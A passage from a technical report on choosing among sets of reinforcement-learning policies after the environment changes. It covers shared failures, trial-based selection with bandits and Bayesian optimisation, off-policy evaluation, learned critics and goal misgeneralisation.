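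All these tests used mazes with deterministic dynamics. Both remedies also depend on ignoring the right information. A skill without access to the agent's location transfers more easily to a new maze, but it cannot adjust to a patch of ice in one spot.

### Testing for shared failures

A more direct check is to run every policy under several rehearsed perturbations and see whether the failures coincide:

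1. Choose perturbations that represent the expected kinds of change, at several strengths.
2. Decide in advance what return counts as success.
3. Run every policy several times under each perturbation, so that one lucky or unlucky run does not decide the result.
4. Record the failures in a table, with a row for each policy and a column for each perturbation.

Suppose three sets of five policies face five perturbations, and every policy fails under exactly one of them. Each policy then has the same failure rate, 20%, but the sets differ in how many policies fail at once:

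| Set | Low friction | Heavy body | Weak left knee | Weak right knee | Shifted camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Set A always has four working policies. Set B has none when the camera shifts, even if its policies have five completely different gaits. Set C always has at least two that work, but three of its policies may depend on the camera in the same way.

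The Vendi score can summarise this table if its similarity function compares failures instead of movements. If two policies have a similarity of 1 when they fail under the same perturbation and 0 otherwise, set A scores 5, set B scores 1 and set C scores about 2.6.

If five policies each fail under 20% of changes and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If their failures are identical, that chance is 20%, which is 625 times as high.

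Even a partly shared weakness removes much of the benefit of having several policies. Suppose 10% of changes disable a camera that all five policies rely on, so all five fail. Under the remaining changes, each policy fails independently with probability 1/9, which keeps its overall failure rate at 20%. The chance that all five fail is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵, or just over 10%. Adding 50 more policies that rely on the same camera would not bring that chance below 10%.

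Cases in which every policy fails can be rare, so counting them is not enough. If at least one policy succeeds on each of 20 perturbations drawn at random from the expected range, the true rate at which all of them fail could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Measuring how often pairs of policies fail together gives an earlier warning. Two policies that each fail 20% of the time should both fail on about 4 of 100 perturbations if their failures are independent, and on about 20 if they always fail on the same ones.

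When every policy in the set fails under the same perturbation, the task may have become impossible, or the set may lack a suitable policy. Training a new policy directly under that perturbation can help distinguish the two cases. If the new policy succeeds, the set has a gap, and the new policy is a candidate to fill it. If it fails, the question remains open, because the training may have been inadequate.

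A perturbation used to improve the set is no longer a fair test of unfamiliar conditions. Some perturbations should therefore stay out of training and tuning until the final check, preferably including a kind of change that none of the others cover. A set tested only with different levels of friction may still fail completely when a camera shifts out of position.

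## Choosing a policy by trials in the changed environment

The simplest way to choose a policy after a change is to run every policy in the set and keep the one with the highest return. This works well if the set is small and trials are safe and easy to run. With few trials, however, a worse policy can get the highest return by chance, and a large set may need more trials than is practical.

### Trial budgets

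Researchers have used very different numbers of trials. Kumar and colleagues run each of SMERL's five skills for one episode. Zahavy and colleagues run ten DOMiNO policies ten times each, then run the chosen policy another 40 times to measure its return. Chalumeau and colleagues run every learned skill 100 times in each changed environment and keep the one with the highest median return.

For a full archive of 1,024 policies, the last procedure takes 102,400 episodes per changed environment. Chalumeau and colleagues could run this many because they used a fast simulator. They call their tests "few-shot" because they don't retrain the policies, although they run many trials. Cully and colleagues' damaged six-legged robot completed about eight trials in 66 seconds. At that pace, 102,400 trials would take nearly ten days of continuous walking.

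### How luck affects the choice

The return of a single trial depends partly on chance factors, such as the exact starting position. Suppose five policies all have an expected return of 70 after the change, and single results vary with a standard deviation of 20. If each policy is tried once and the variation is independent and normally distributed, the best of the five results will be about 93 on average, which overestimates that policy's expected return by 1.16 standard deviations.

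Averaging n trials of each policy divides this error by √n, while adding more policies increases it:

| Equally good policies | Trials of each | Total trials | Average error in the winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.16 standard deviations |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 3.25 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 102,400 | 0.32 |

When the policies are not equally good, luck can make the wrong one win. For two policies whose true returns differ by d standard deviations, the chance of picking the worse one after n trials of each is

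Φ(−d√(n/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the policies differ by half a standard deviation, the chance is 36% after one trial each and 13% after ten. Reducing it to 5% takes 22 trials each. Halving the difference between the policies quadruples the number of trials needed.

However, choosing the worse of two similar policies reduces performance only slightly. In this example, a 36% chance of losing half a standard deviation gives an average selection gap of 0.18 standard deviations. With two policies and one trial each, the average gap is never more than about 0.24 standard deviations, because the better policy scores higher more often as the difference between the policies grows.

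Testing the policies under the same conditions also helps, because some of the luck then affects them equally. If their results have a correlation of 0.75, the chance of a wrong choice after one trial each falls from 36% to 24%. If the policies, the environment and the starting state involve no randomness, one trial of each policy is enough.

### Why the winner needs new trials

The winning policy's result in the trials used to choose it is usually too high, as with the lucky policies in an archive. New trials of the same policy do not have this bias, so Zahavy and colleagues ran their winner another 40 times. Without those runs, the best-scoring of ten exact copies of an ordinary policy would have appeared to beat the original by about half a standard deviation.

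Chalumeau and colleagues do not mention running the selected policy again after choosing it. If their reported results come from the same 100 runs used to select it, they slightly favour large archives. If the policies were equally good and their results normally distributed, the highest of 1,024 medians would be about 0.41 standard deviations too high, compared with 0.15 for the highest of five.

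New trials of the winner do not improve the choice itself, but they can show whether the chosen policy is good enough to use.

### A guarantee that assumes perfect selection

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, propose keeping a varied collection of policies for controlling the cooling of a data centre. They write that the policy selected from such a set will perform "at least as well as any single policy in the set". To show this, they define J_max as the highest true return in the set and observe that

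J_max ≥ J(π) for every policy π in the set.

The inequality is true by definition, but J_max is the best-in-set return, which the selected return equals only if the selection gap is zero. Suppose two policies have true returns of 80 and 75, and single results have a standard deviation of 10. Trying each policy once and choosing the one with the higher result gives an average return of 78.2, while always using the first policy gives 80. Adding a policy to a set can therefore lower the selected return, even though it can never lower the best-in-set return.

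Selecting a policy by trials can do worse than choosing at random. Suppose a steady policy always has a return of 50, while an erratic one has a return of 60 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 36. After one trial each, the erratic policy has the higher return 60% of the time, so the selected policy's return averages 41.6, compared with 43 for a random choice. Comparing averages over more trials would favor the steady policy, but comparing medians, as Chalumeau and colleagues do, would almost always select the erratic one, because its median is 60.

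Zhang, Yan and their co-authors also suggest combining policies by voting or averaging. This can fail even when every policy in the set is good. If one policy passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, the average of their actions may lead straight into the tree.

### Using an archive to guide the trials

Trying each of the roughly 13,000 gaits in Cully and colleagues' archive once on the damaged robot would have taken about 30 hours. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, avoids this by using each result to update its predictions for similar gaits too.

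The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers determined each gait. The behaviour descriptor was the share of time each of the six legs touched the ground, with five possible values per leg. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, of which MAP-Elites filled about 83% in simulation before the robot was damaged. The search on the real robot then works as follows:

1. Take each gait's simulated speed as the first prediction of its speed on the damaged robot, with low confidence.
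2. Pick a gait that has a high predicted speed, a very uncertain one, or some of both.
3. Run it and measure the robot's speed with the onboard depth camera.
4. Correct the prediction for that gait, and correct the predictions for other gaits according to how similar their descriptors are.
5. Stop if a tested gait is faster than 90% of the highest speed now predicted for any gait. Otherwise, return to step 2.

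This is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to decide where to test next. The model here is a Gaussian process, which gives both a predicted speed and an uncertainty for every gait. If measurement error is negligible, the first trial changes the prediction for a gait x to

m(x) + ρ · (y₁ − m(x₁))

where m is the simulated speed, x₁ is the gait tested, y₁ is its measured speed, and ρ is the assumed correlation between the two gaits. The correlation is 1 for the tested gait itself and falls towards 0 as the descriptors become more different. The variance of the prediction shrinks to 1 − ρ² of its original value.

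Suppose the robot first tries gait A, which should walk at 0.32 metres per second but manages only 0.04:

| Gait | First prediction | Correlation with A | New prediction | Variance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 1 | 0.04 | 0% |
| B | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 19% |
| C | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 99% |

The model now predicts that gait B will be almost as bad as A, although the robot has never tried B. Gait C has both the highest prediction and the greatest uncertainty, so the robot tries it next. If C walks at 0.23, the search stops unless the model predicts more than about 0.26 for some other gait.

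The stopping rule compares a measured speed with predicted speeds, not with the true speed of the best gait in the archive. If a gait was slow in simulation but suits the damage, the robot may stop before trying it, which leaves a selection gap. Overestimating a gait's speed does less harm, because the robot wastes a trial on it but then corrects the prediction.

### The damage tests

Cully and colleagues tested the robot in six conditions. For each condition, they ran the search five times with each of eight separately built archives, or 240 times in total. The table gives the median speed in metres per second, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets, and the speed of a standard hand-designed gait:

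| Condition | Selected gait | Standard gait |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 (0.26–0.36) | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 (0.18–0.31) | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 (0.18–0.26) | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 (0.17–0.26) | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 (0.12–0.24) | 0.05 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.30 (0.21–0.33) | 0.12 |

The undamaged robot needed a median of 3 trials. With the four kinds of damage, the median was 8 trials, and the 95th percentile was 16 trials and 134 seconds.

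The archive was essential to this speed. When Cully and colleagues applied standard Bayesian optimisation directly to the 36 numbers that control a gait, it found no working gait. The choice of descriptor mattered less, because results were similar when they described gaits by the orientation of the robot's body or by six measures picked at random from a list of 63.

They also tested an eight-joint robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, with 14 kinds of damage such as a stuck joint. The descriptor was the position of the arm's tip, and the archive kept the arm posture with the most even joint angles for each position. After the damage, the objective changed to minimising the distance between the tip and the bin. The tip usually came within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre in fewer than ten trials.

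The method saves trials only if the damage affects gaits with similar descriptors in similar ways. It also helps little with a set of five policies, because the agent can try them one by one.

### Bandit algorithms

Testing every policy equally often wastes trials on policies that have already done badly. A bandit algorithm decides after each episode which policy to run next. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits": a gambler must divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. The usual aim is to minimise regret, the return lost by not using the best policy from the start:

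regret after H episodes = H × (best policy's expected return) − (total return collected)

This aim suits a robot that has to keep working during the search. If only the final choice matters and not the losses during the trials, as in Kumar and colleagues' tests, it makes sense to use more trials to tell the leading candidates apart.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms score each policy by its average return plus a bonus for uncertainty, then run the policy with the highest score. Suppose policy A has averaged 8 over 20 episodes and has a bonus of 0.5, while policy B has averaged 6 over 2 episodes and has a bonus of 3. A scores 8.5 and B scores 9, so the algorithm runs B. If B does badly again, its average and its bonus both fall, and the algorithm returns to A.

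*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) applies this approach to a four-legged robot, using policies that differ in how cautious they are. Training maximises average return but also requires the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes to stay above a set level, so a smaller α puts more weight on rare, severe failures. No single level of caution was best in all eight simulated environments, which had changes such as delayed motor commands or rough ground.

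Their algorithm scores each policy by

μ + √(2vL/N) + 3RL/N

where μ and v are the mean and variance of the policy's returns so far, N is the number of episodes it has run, R is the range of possible returns, and L is a term that grows slowly with the total number of episodes. Policies with erratic returns therefore keep a large bonus for longer.

On the real robot, the algorithm chose among two cautious policies and one that ordinary PPO training had produced. The "grass" was artificial turf with soft cones, 11 centimetres tall, hidden underneath. The table combines separate tests of each policy, with 15 runs per surface, and the algorithm's choices after 5,000 time steps, or about two minutes, averaged over seven runs:

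| Surface | Policy | Success rate | Reward per second | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | α = 0.05 | 100% | 1.05 | 0% |
| Flat | α = 0.25 | 100% | 1.31 | 0% |
| Flat | PPO | 100% | 1.35 | 100% |
| Ramp | α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 0% |
| Ramp | α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 100% |
| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 1.18 | 0% |
| Grass | α = 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 | 0% |
| Grass | α = 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 | 53% |
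| Grass | PPO | 55% | 1.09 | 47% |

On flat ground and on the ramp, the algorithm settled on the policy with the highest reward. On grass it remained split between two policies, which Zeng and Dixit attribute to the policies' similar average rewards and high variance. The split reduced the reward only slightly, since the two averages differed by just 0.05 per second. The top two policies were just as close on flat ground, so agreement across seven runs is modest evidence that the PPO policy was really better there.

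More seriously, the algorithm abandoned the policy that stayed upright most often on grass. That policy succeeded in 85% of runs but moved slowly, and the algorithm compared policies only by training reward. With 15 runs per policy, the difference between 85% and 60% is about four runs, so it could be partly luck. But even perfect estimates of the average reward would have led to the same choice.

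A bandit of this kind also learns about each policy separately, so it has to try every policy at least once before it can favour any. With an archive of 1,024 policies, that would take 1,024 trials. Bayesian optimisation avoids having to try every policy by assuming that similar policies have similar returns.

### Choosing a different policy in each state

The best policy may depend on the agent's current state. A robot might need one gait on ice and another on gravel, even within the same episode. A contextual bandit chooses a policy based on the current state.

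*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method of this kind called HiP3. It first learns a model of the environment from recorded data, then uses the model to train up to 100 policies. Some aim for the highest predicted return, while others stay where the model's predictions are most certain. In the changed environment, HiP3 runs each policy once and keeps the best five. At every step after that, it chooses one of the five by giving each policy k the score

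w_k · s + ω√(s · A_k⁻¹ s)

where s is the current state as a list of numbers. The first term predicts the policy's immediate reward in that state from its past rewards. The matrix A_k records the states in which the policy has acted, so the second term is larger in states unlike those. The constant ω sets how strongly the algorithm favours uncertain policies.

The tests used simulated robots with altered gravity, friction and rewards. When choosing among the same candidate policies, this rule did better on most tasks than a single fixed policy or bandits that ignored the state. The most frequently chosen policy accounted for 42% of steps on average, so HiP3 switched between policies. A more flexible, nonlinear version of the rule scored slightly lower, averaging 77.8 against 82.1 on four tasks.

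HiP3 also continues to train whichever policy it has just used, so its results depend on this training as well as on selection. The selection rule learns only from the immediate reward, so it could abandon a policy too early. For example, a policy that crouches before a jump may earn less at first and more afterwards, but the rule could switch to another policy before the jump.

The comparison with other methods allows 100,000 steps of further training in the changed environment but does not count the trials used to rank the policies initially. With 100 policies and up to 500 steps each, those trials could add 50,000 steps. Keeping the top five policies after one trial each is safer than keeping only the top one, because a good policy can have a slightly unlucky trial and still make the top five.

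### Costly or dangerous trials

Every procedure so far is based on the assumption that a bad trial only wastes time. If each trial has a 2% chance of breaking the robot, the risk of breaking it is 10% over five trials and 87% over 100. Accepting the first policy that is good enough may then be better than searching for the best one. Cully and colleagues' 90% rule is already similar, and a stricter limit on risk would justify stopping even earlier.

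A few successful trials are weak evidence that a policy is safe. A policy that falls in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of completing ten trials without a fall, and still has about a 5% chance of completing 59. Zeng and Dixit suggest including a measure of risk when choosing a policy, but ranking policies by their worst 5% of results would take many trials, since only one result in 20 would count.

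If the agent also learns during its trials, its performance may get worse before it improves. In 24 runs on eight tasks, HiP3's score dropped at first and took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its starting level. The slowest run took 38,000 steps. The researchers suggest keeping one of the original policies as a fallback.

For data centres, Zhang, Yan and colleagues do most of the testing in a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with sensor data from the real system. Before each control decision, the simulation tests the action that each policy proposes and replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. An engineer can review the best candidate before it reaches the real cooling system. This avoids dangerous experiments, but only if the simulation includes the change in the real system. If the simulation has no way to represent a leak, for example, adjusting its existing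 settings may not reproduce the leak's effects.

In the case study, one policy saved 4.09% of energy compared with standard control, and another saved 3.08%. Both figures come from the simulation, not the physical cooling system. The difference between the policies is smaller than the simulation's average error of 1.86% in total cooling power. Errors that affect both policies equally would cancel out in the comparison, but these results cannot show how much of the error is shared.

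### When the environment keeps changing

If the environment changes again, the best policy may change too. Zeng and Dixit's algorithm assumes that each policy's average return stays the same, so old results can delay its switch to a better policy. Suppose a policy has averaged 80 over 1,000 episodes, and its return then drops to 40 while another policy still averages 70. If the algorithm compares only averages, the first policy must run for 334 more episodes before its average falls below 70.

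Zeng and Dixit suggest using only recent results. *β-DQN* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) does this with a sliding window when choosing among policies during training, when returns change because the policies are still learning. It considers only the last L episodes and retries any policy that it has not used in that time. In the example above, with five policies and a window of 50 episodes, the average would fall below 70 after about 12 episodes instead of 334.

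With a shorter window, selection reacts faster but requires more retries. With five policies and a window of 50, at least 4 in every 50 episodes go to policies other than the one currently rated best. With ten policies and a window of 20, at least 9 in every 20 do. These episodes provide useful experience during training, but a deployed robot may fall during them.

Another option is to search again only when performance drops, as Cully and colleagues' robot does. This avoids regular retries but misses changes that would allow better performance. If someone repairs a broken leg, the robot's limping gait may work as well as before, so the robot won't search for a faster one. In the tests above, the median speed was 0.30 metres per second with a makeshift repair and 0.21 with a missing leg, so a robot that kept limping after a repair could be substantially slower than it needs to be.

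## Choosing a policy without trials in the changed environment

Sometimes no trials are possible, as when a robot has to cross a damaged bridge and can't first test each of its gaits there. The selection rule must then rank the policies by a proxy, a number available without running them in the changed environment. The proxy has to put a good policy first, but it doesn't have to predict returns accurately.

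*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses two measures of a proxy's success. Rank correlation compares the proxy's order with the true order. Regret, or the selection gap, is the true return of the best candidate minus that of the candidate the proxy ranks first. A proxy can have a high rank correlation and still have high regret. Suppose five policies have true returns of 90, 40, 39, 38 and 37, and the proxy swaps only the top two. The rank correlation is 0.9, but the regret is 50. A shortlist of the proxy's top two would contain the best policy, so even an imperfect proxy can reduce the number of trials needed later.

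### Training return

Ranking by training return works if the change leaves the best policy in first place, even if it lowers every return. SMERL's skills broke this condition when a force acted on a joint. Large robot models can break it too. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *RLDX-1 Technical Report*, compare models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and LIBERO-Plus alters those tasks, for example by moving the camera or changing the lighting. The table gives success rates:

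| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| RLDX-1 | 97.8% | 86.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 96.7% | 72.6% |
| π0 | 94.1% | 54.6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 86.5% | 66.3% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 64.2% |

Model scores on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus have a rank correlation of 0.83, and the same model is best on both. But someone choosing between π0 and π0-FAST by their LIBERO scores would pick the one that does worse on LIBERO-Plus. The gap between π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 also grows from 0.2 points on LIBERO to 13.9 points on LIBERO-Plus.

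Near-ties like that one are normal in a set of policies trained with a near-optimality threshold, and small differences in training return are weak evidence of which policies will still perform well after the environment changes.

### Return under rehearsed perturbations

Engineers can also rank the policies by their returns under the rehearsed perturbations they used to check the set for shared failures. This ranking holds if the real change affects the policies in much the same way as the rehearsed ones. But rehearsing low friction, for example, may favour a gait with short steps, which may be the worst choice under a heavy load.

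An average score over the perturbations is a less reliable guide when the best policy differs from one perturbation to the next, because the average depends on how many of each kind the engineers included. They can estimate how much this affects the choice by leaving out one kind at a time, choosing a policy using the others, and measuring its selection gap on the kind left out. If the gap is large, a single ranking is not enough, and the engineers need a selection rule that takes into account evidence of which change has occurred.

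### Estimates from logged data

Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's return from data collected by running another policy, called the logging policy. It suits a robot that has kept working since its environment changed but has used only one policy from its set.

The basic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to logged actions that the candidate policy is more likely to take. Suppose a forest path forks. The logging policy goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. In 100 trips it went left 80 times, with an average return of 50, and right 20 times, with an average return of 90. The candidate goes left with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.9. Each trip's weight is its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the logging policy:

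left: 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125

right: 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5

estimated return = (80 × 0.125 × 50 + 20 × 4.5 × 90) / 100 = 86

The unweighted average, 58, is the logging policy's own return.

The 20 trips to the right supply 94% of the estimate, so a few lucky ones could distort it. The effective sample size, a common measure of this problem, is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 25, so the 100 trips are about as informative as 25 trips by the candidate.

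Longer episodes are much harder, because the weights multiply. With ten such forks in a row, the candidate goes right every time in 35% of its episodes. The logging policy does so in about one in ten million episodes, and that episode would have a weight of about 3.4 million.

This problem is worst for diverse sets, because training pushed their members apart. *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (2024) points out that each policy's guarantee depends on how much the policy overlaps with the data. Estimates are reliable for skills that resemble the logging policy but noisy for very different ones, which may rank first by luck.

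If the logging policy had always gone left, the log would contain no trips to the right. Every logged trip would have a weight of 0.1, and the estimate would be 0.1 × 50 = 5 instead of 86. The average weight would reveal the problem, because it would be 0.1 when it should be close to 1. Missing data causes a similar error in an algorithm from *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). If a state-action pair is missing from the data, the algorithm sets the probability of every next state to zero, so a policy that takes that action receives no reward afterwards in the calculation. This underestimates the value of unfamiliar skills when rewards are positive and overestimates it when every step has a negative reward.

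More varied logging reduces the gaps in the data but can increase the variance of the estimate. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas and Persson, 2026) shows that concentrating on high-reward actions reduces this variance but risks missing actions that the candidate policy would take.

Data from before the change cause a different failure. Suppose a tree fell on the right-hand path after the 100 trips, so that going right now returns 0. The candidate's true return is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5, but the estimate is still 86. The average weight and the effective sample size also stay the same, so they give no warning. Importance weights correct for differences in how often the policies choose each action, but not for changes in what an action returns. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which ranks advertising policies from logs, explicitly assumes that showing a given advertisement to a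 given user has the same distribution of rewards as when the data were logged.

Correcting for new dynamics requires a second set of weights, the ratios of the new transition probabilities to the old. *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (2021) estimates such ratios. In its grid-world tests, ordinary importance weighting got worse as the candidate policy moved away from the logging policy, while its own method did well across a range of policies. Estimating the ratios still requires some information about the changed environment, and the ratio is undefined for an event that was impossible before, such as being stopped by a fallen tree.

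*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most papers on learning from fixed datasets avoid the selection problem by reporting results for the best settings. This report calls such a result a best-in-set return.

### A learned critic

A critic can score a policy by predicting its return from the starting state. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared such scores with actual returns. For two training methods that keep a policy close to the recorded behaviour, the rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks when a separate critic evaluated the finished policy. For D4PG, which lacks that restriction, the correlation was quite low on simulated locomotion tasks. A critic's scores are therefore least reliable for policies that act unlike its training data, and a diverse set contains such policies.

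These tests did not involve a changed environment. A critic trained before a change predicts returns under the old dynamics, so its ranking of the policies stays reliable only if its errors after the change are similar for every policy. The returns of the policy in use provide a partial check, because if they keep falling short of the critic's predictions, there is little reason to trust its scores for the unused policies.

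### Reusing stored policies without interaction

Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia (2026), in *LEVER*, go further and both rank and combine stored policies without running them in the environment. Their policies move through small grids, and each has learned one objective, such as reaching the exit, collecting gold or avoiding hazards. A new task adds several of these rewards together. Lever works in three stages:

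1. Match a written description of the task to descriptions of the stored policies.
2. Summarise each matching policy by its successor features, and use a model trained on past policies to predict its return.
3. Combine the best candidates by adding their stored values for each action, using only state-action pairs that all of them have recorded.

Adding the values is exact when the discount factor γ is 0, because an action's value is then just its immediate reward. In this setting, Lever's returns were close to those of policies trained from scratch, and it took much less time. Keeping the top three candidates for each objective, instead of just the best, gave most of the available improvement.

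Summing the policies' values can favour the wrong action when later rewards count. Suppose going up leads to a fork with gold worth 10 on the left and an exit worth 10 on the right, and the agent can reach only one of them. Going up has a value of 10 under the gold policy and 10 under the exit policy, so the sum is 20. If going down leads to a combined reward of 12, the agent still goes up and gets only 10. Lever's performance fell when Vitenko and colleagues summed the values of policies trained with γ = 0.99.

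Vitenko and colleagues also evaluated every stored policy directly on the new task to find the best return available. They attribute the difference between this upper bound and Lever's results to errors in matching and ranking, so the loss is mainly a selection gap. The tests used grids with deterministic dynamics and changed only the reward. If a wall moved, some of the stored transitions would be wrong, and Lever would have no new data to correct them.

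### Choosing actions instead of policies

A critic can also choose among the actions that a single policy proposes. Kim and colleagues tested this on a humanoid robot that had to twist a light bulb until it lit. At each decision, the policy proposed eight short sequences of actions, and the robot carried out the one that the critic scored highest. They tested three versions of the policy, each with one more round of reinforcement learning than the last.

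The critic helped the least trained version, cutting the average number of twisting attempts from 8.5 to 4.9. It made the two better-trained versions worse, adding 2.3 and 2.2 attempts. Giving the critic 32 sequences instead of eight did not help the least trained version any further.

The researchers had made the policy's actions more random to get varied proposals. They suggest that this helped the first version find better movements but pushed the later versions away from movements that were already good. The critic may also be partly responsible, because it used features from the first version of the policy and so may have been less accurate for the later ones. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and the environment stayed the same throughout.

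Choosing actions differs from choosing policies in several ways:

- **Timing.** A policy choice needs one estimate of each policy's return over the whole episode. An action choice needs new estimates every few steps, which gives the critic more chances both to make errors and to correct them.
- **Consistency.** One policy normally follows through on its own plan. Successive action choices may come from different plans, such as passing a tree on the left and then on the right.
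- **Range.** The candidate actions all come from one policy. If it never proposes the long way round a fallen tree, the critic cannot choose that route.

### Recognising the current conditions

If the agent can tell from its sensors which change has occurred, it can use the policy that did best under that change in rehearsal. This works only if that policy also does best under the real change.

Kim and colleagues tested this kind of recognition within single policies. Their humanoid trained to pick boxes from a conveyor belt at two speeds, then was tested at those speeds and two in between. RLDX-1, which uses several video frames to detect motion, succeeded in every trial at the trained speeds and in 75% at the new ones. Two other models always moved as if the belt were running at one of the trained speeds. GR00T N1.6 succeeded only at the two lower speeds, while π0.5 worked at the highest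 speed but largely failed at the one just below it.

A selector could fail in the same way, by treating a new condition as a familiar one. The new speeds lay between the trained ones, so the results do not show what would happen on a faster belt. Each speed had only six trials.

### Equal training returns, different goals

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top left corner during training. One policy might go to the cheese and another to the corner. If the cheese is always in the corner, both earn the same return, and more such training episodes would not distinguish between them.

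Now suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes, and that the agent's return is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. In training, the cheese policy has an average return of 1 and the corner policy 0.99. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the cheese policy still has a return of 1, but the corner policy's return falls to 0. A near-optimality threshold of 90% would admit the corner policy even if the cheese were outside the corner in 10% of training mazes.

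Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let α be the share of training situations that separate the two goals, β the share after deployment, and C a lower limit on the return lost by pursuing the wrong goal in such a situation, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, some policy within ε of the best training return pursues the wrong goal and loses more than βC after deployment.

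Learning several policies does not guarantee a good choice in the changed environment. If the cheese is always in the corner of the training mazes, a policy that goes to the cheese and one that goes to the corner follow the same routes, so a diversity reward based on those routes does not favor keeping both. Even if the set contains both, choosing between them requires evidence from outside the training mazes.

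Reading the policy can sometimes provide that evidence. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees that people can inspect. In one test, the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava never moved. The tree solved this grid, but its rules showed that it had not learned the general task. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected.

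### What training reward selects

Reward can reinforce a policy that fails in other environments. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, set up this situation in a small language model, which they first trained to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse.

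The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to 0% on B questions, although the questions differed only in their label. Training on B questions instead had the opposite effect. Training had only changed which policy the model used, so the model still had the ability to answer.

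A simplified mathematical model explains the selection. If policy i has weight wᵢ in the mixture and an expected reward of rᵢ, gradient training changes its score at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward of the mixture)

and a higher score means a higher weight. Suppose three policies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so their scores change at rates of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The third policy dies out. The first pulls further ahead of the second although both earn the same reward, so a policy can owe its lead to its starting weight alone.

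The pattern held with 20 policies, each answering questions with three of six labels. After training on questions with three of the labels, the model correctly answered about 60% of questions with those labels and none with the others. In another version, each policy refused questions labelled with a year later than its cutoff. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions promoted the policies with those cutoffs in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Regular retraining on recent data can therefore keep selecting policies that fail on later data. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put the failing policies into the model, so their results do not show how often ordinary training produces such policies.

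Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied preferences that arose without being built in. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects. A model that gave each object one score per agent correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.7% of held-out pairs. The agents' behaviour was therefore mostly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between objects.

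Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. Two agents can therefore do equally well on their latest task but make different choices elsewhere because of what they learned earlier.

This means training history might help in selecting a policy. Brown and Young built a model that simulates how an agent's preferences change during training and fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a variant that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. All the agents used the same type of network and the same training algorithm, and each training sequence was run with only one random seed.

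### Broader training and minimax regret

One way to address goal misgeneralisation is to include training situations in which the intended and unintended goals require different behaviour. Domain randomisation does this by drawing training environments at random from a broad range. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite earlier work in which moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to prevent the failure in the video game CoinRun. In their own mazes, the required share of such levels was about 1% in one environment and 10% in the other two.

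Minimax-regret training looks for such situations and practises them more often. Regret in an environment θ is the best achievable return there minus the policy's own, and the aim is

min over π of [ max over θ of ( max over π′ of R(π′, θ) − R(π, θ) ) ]

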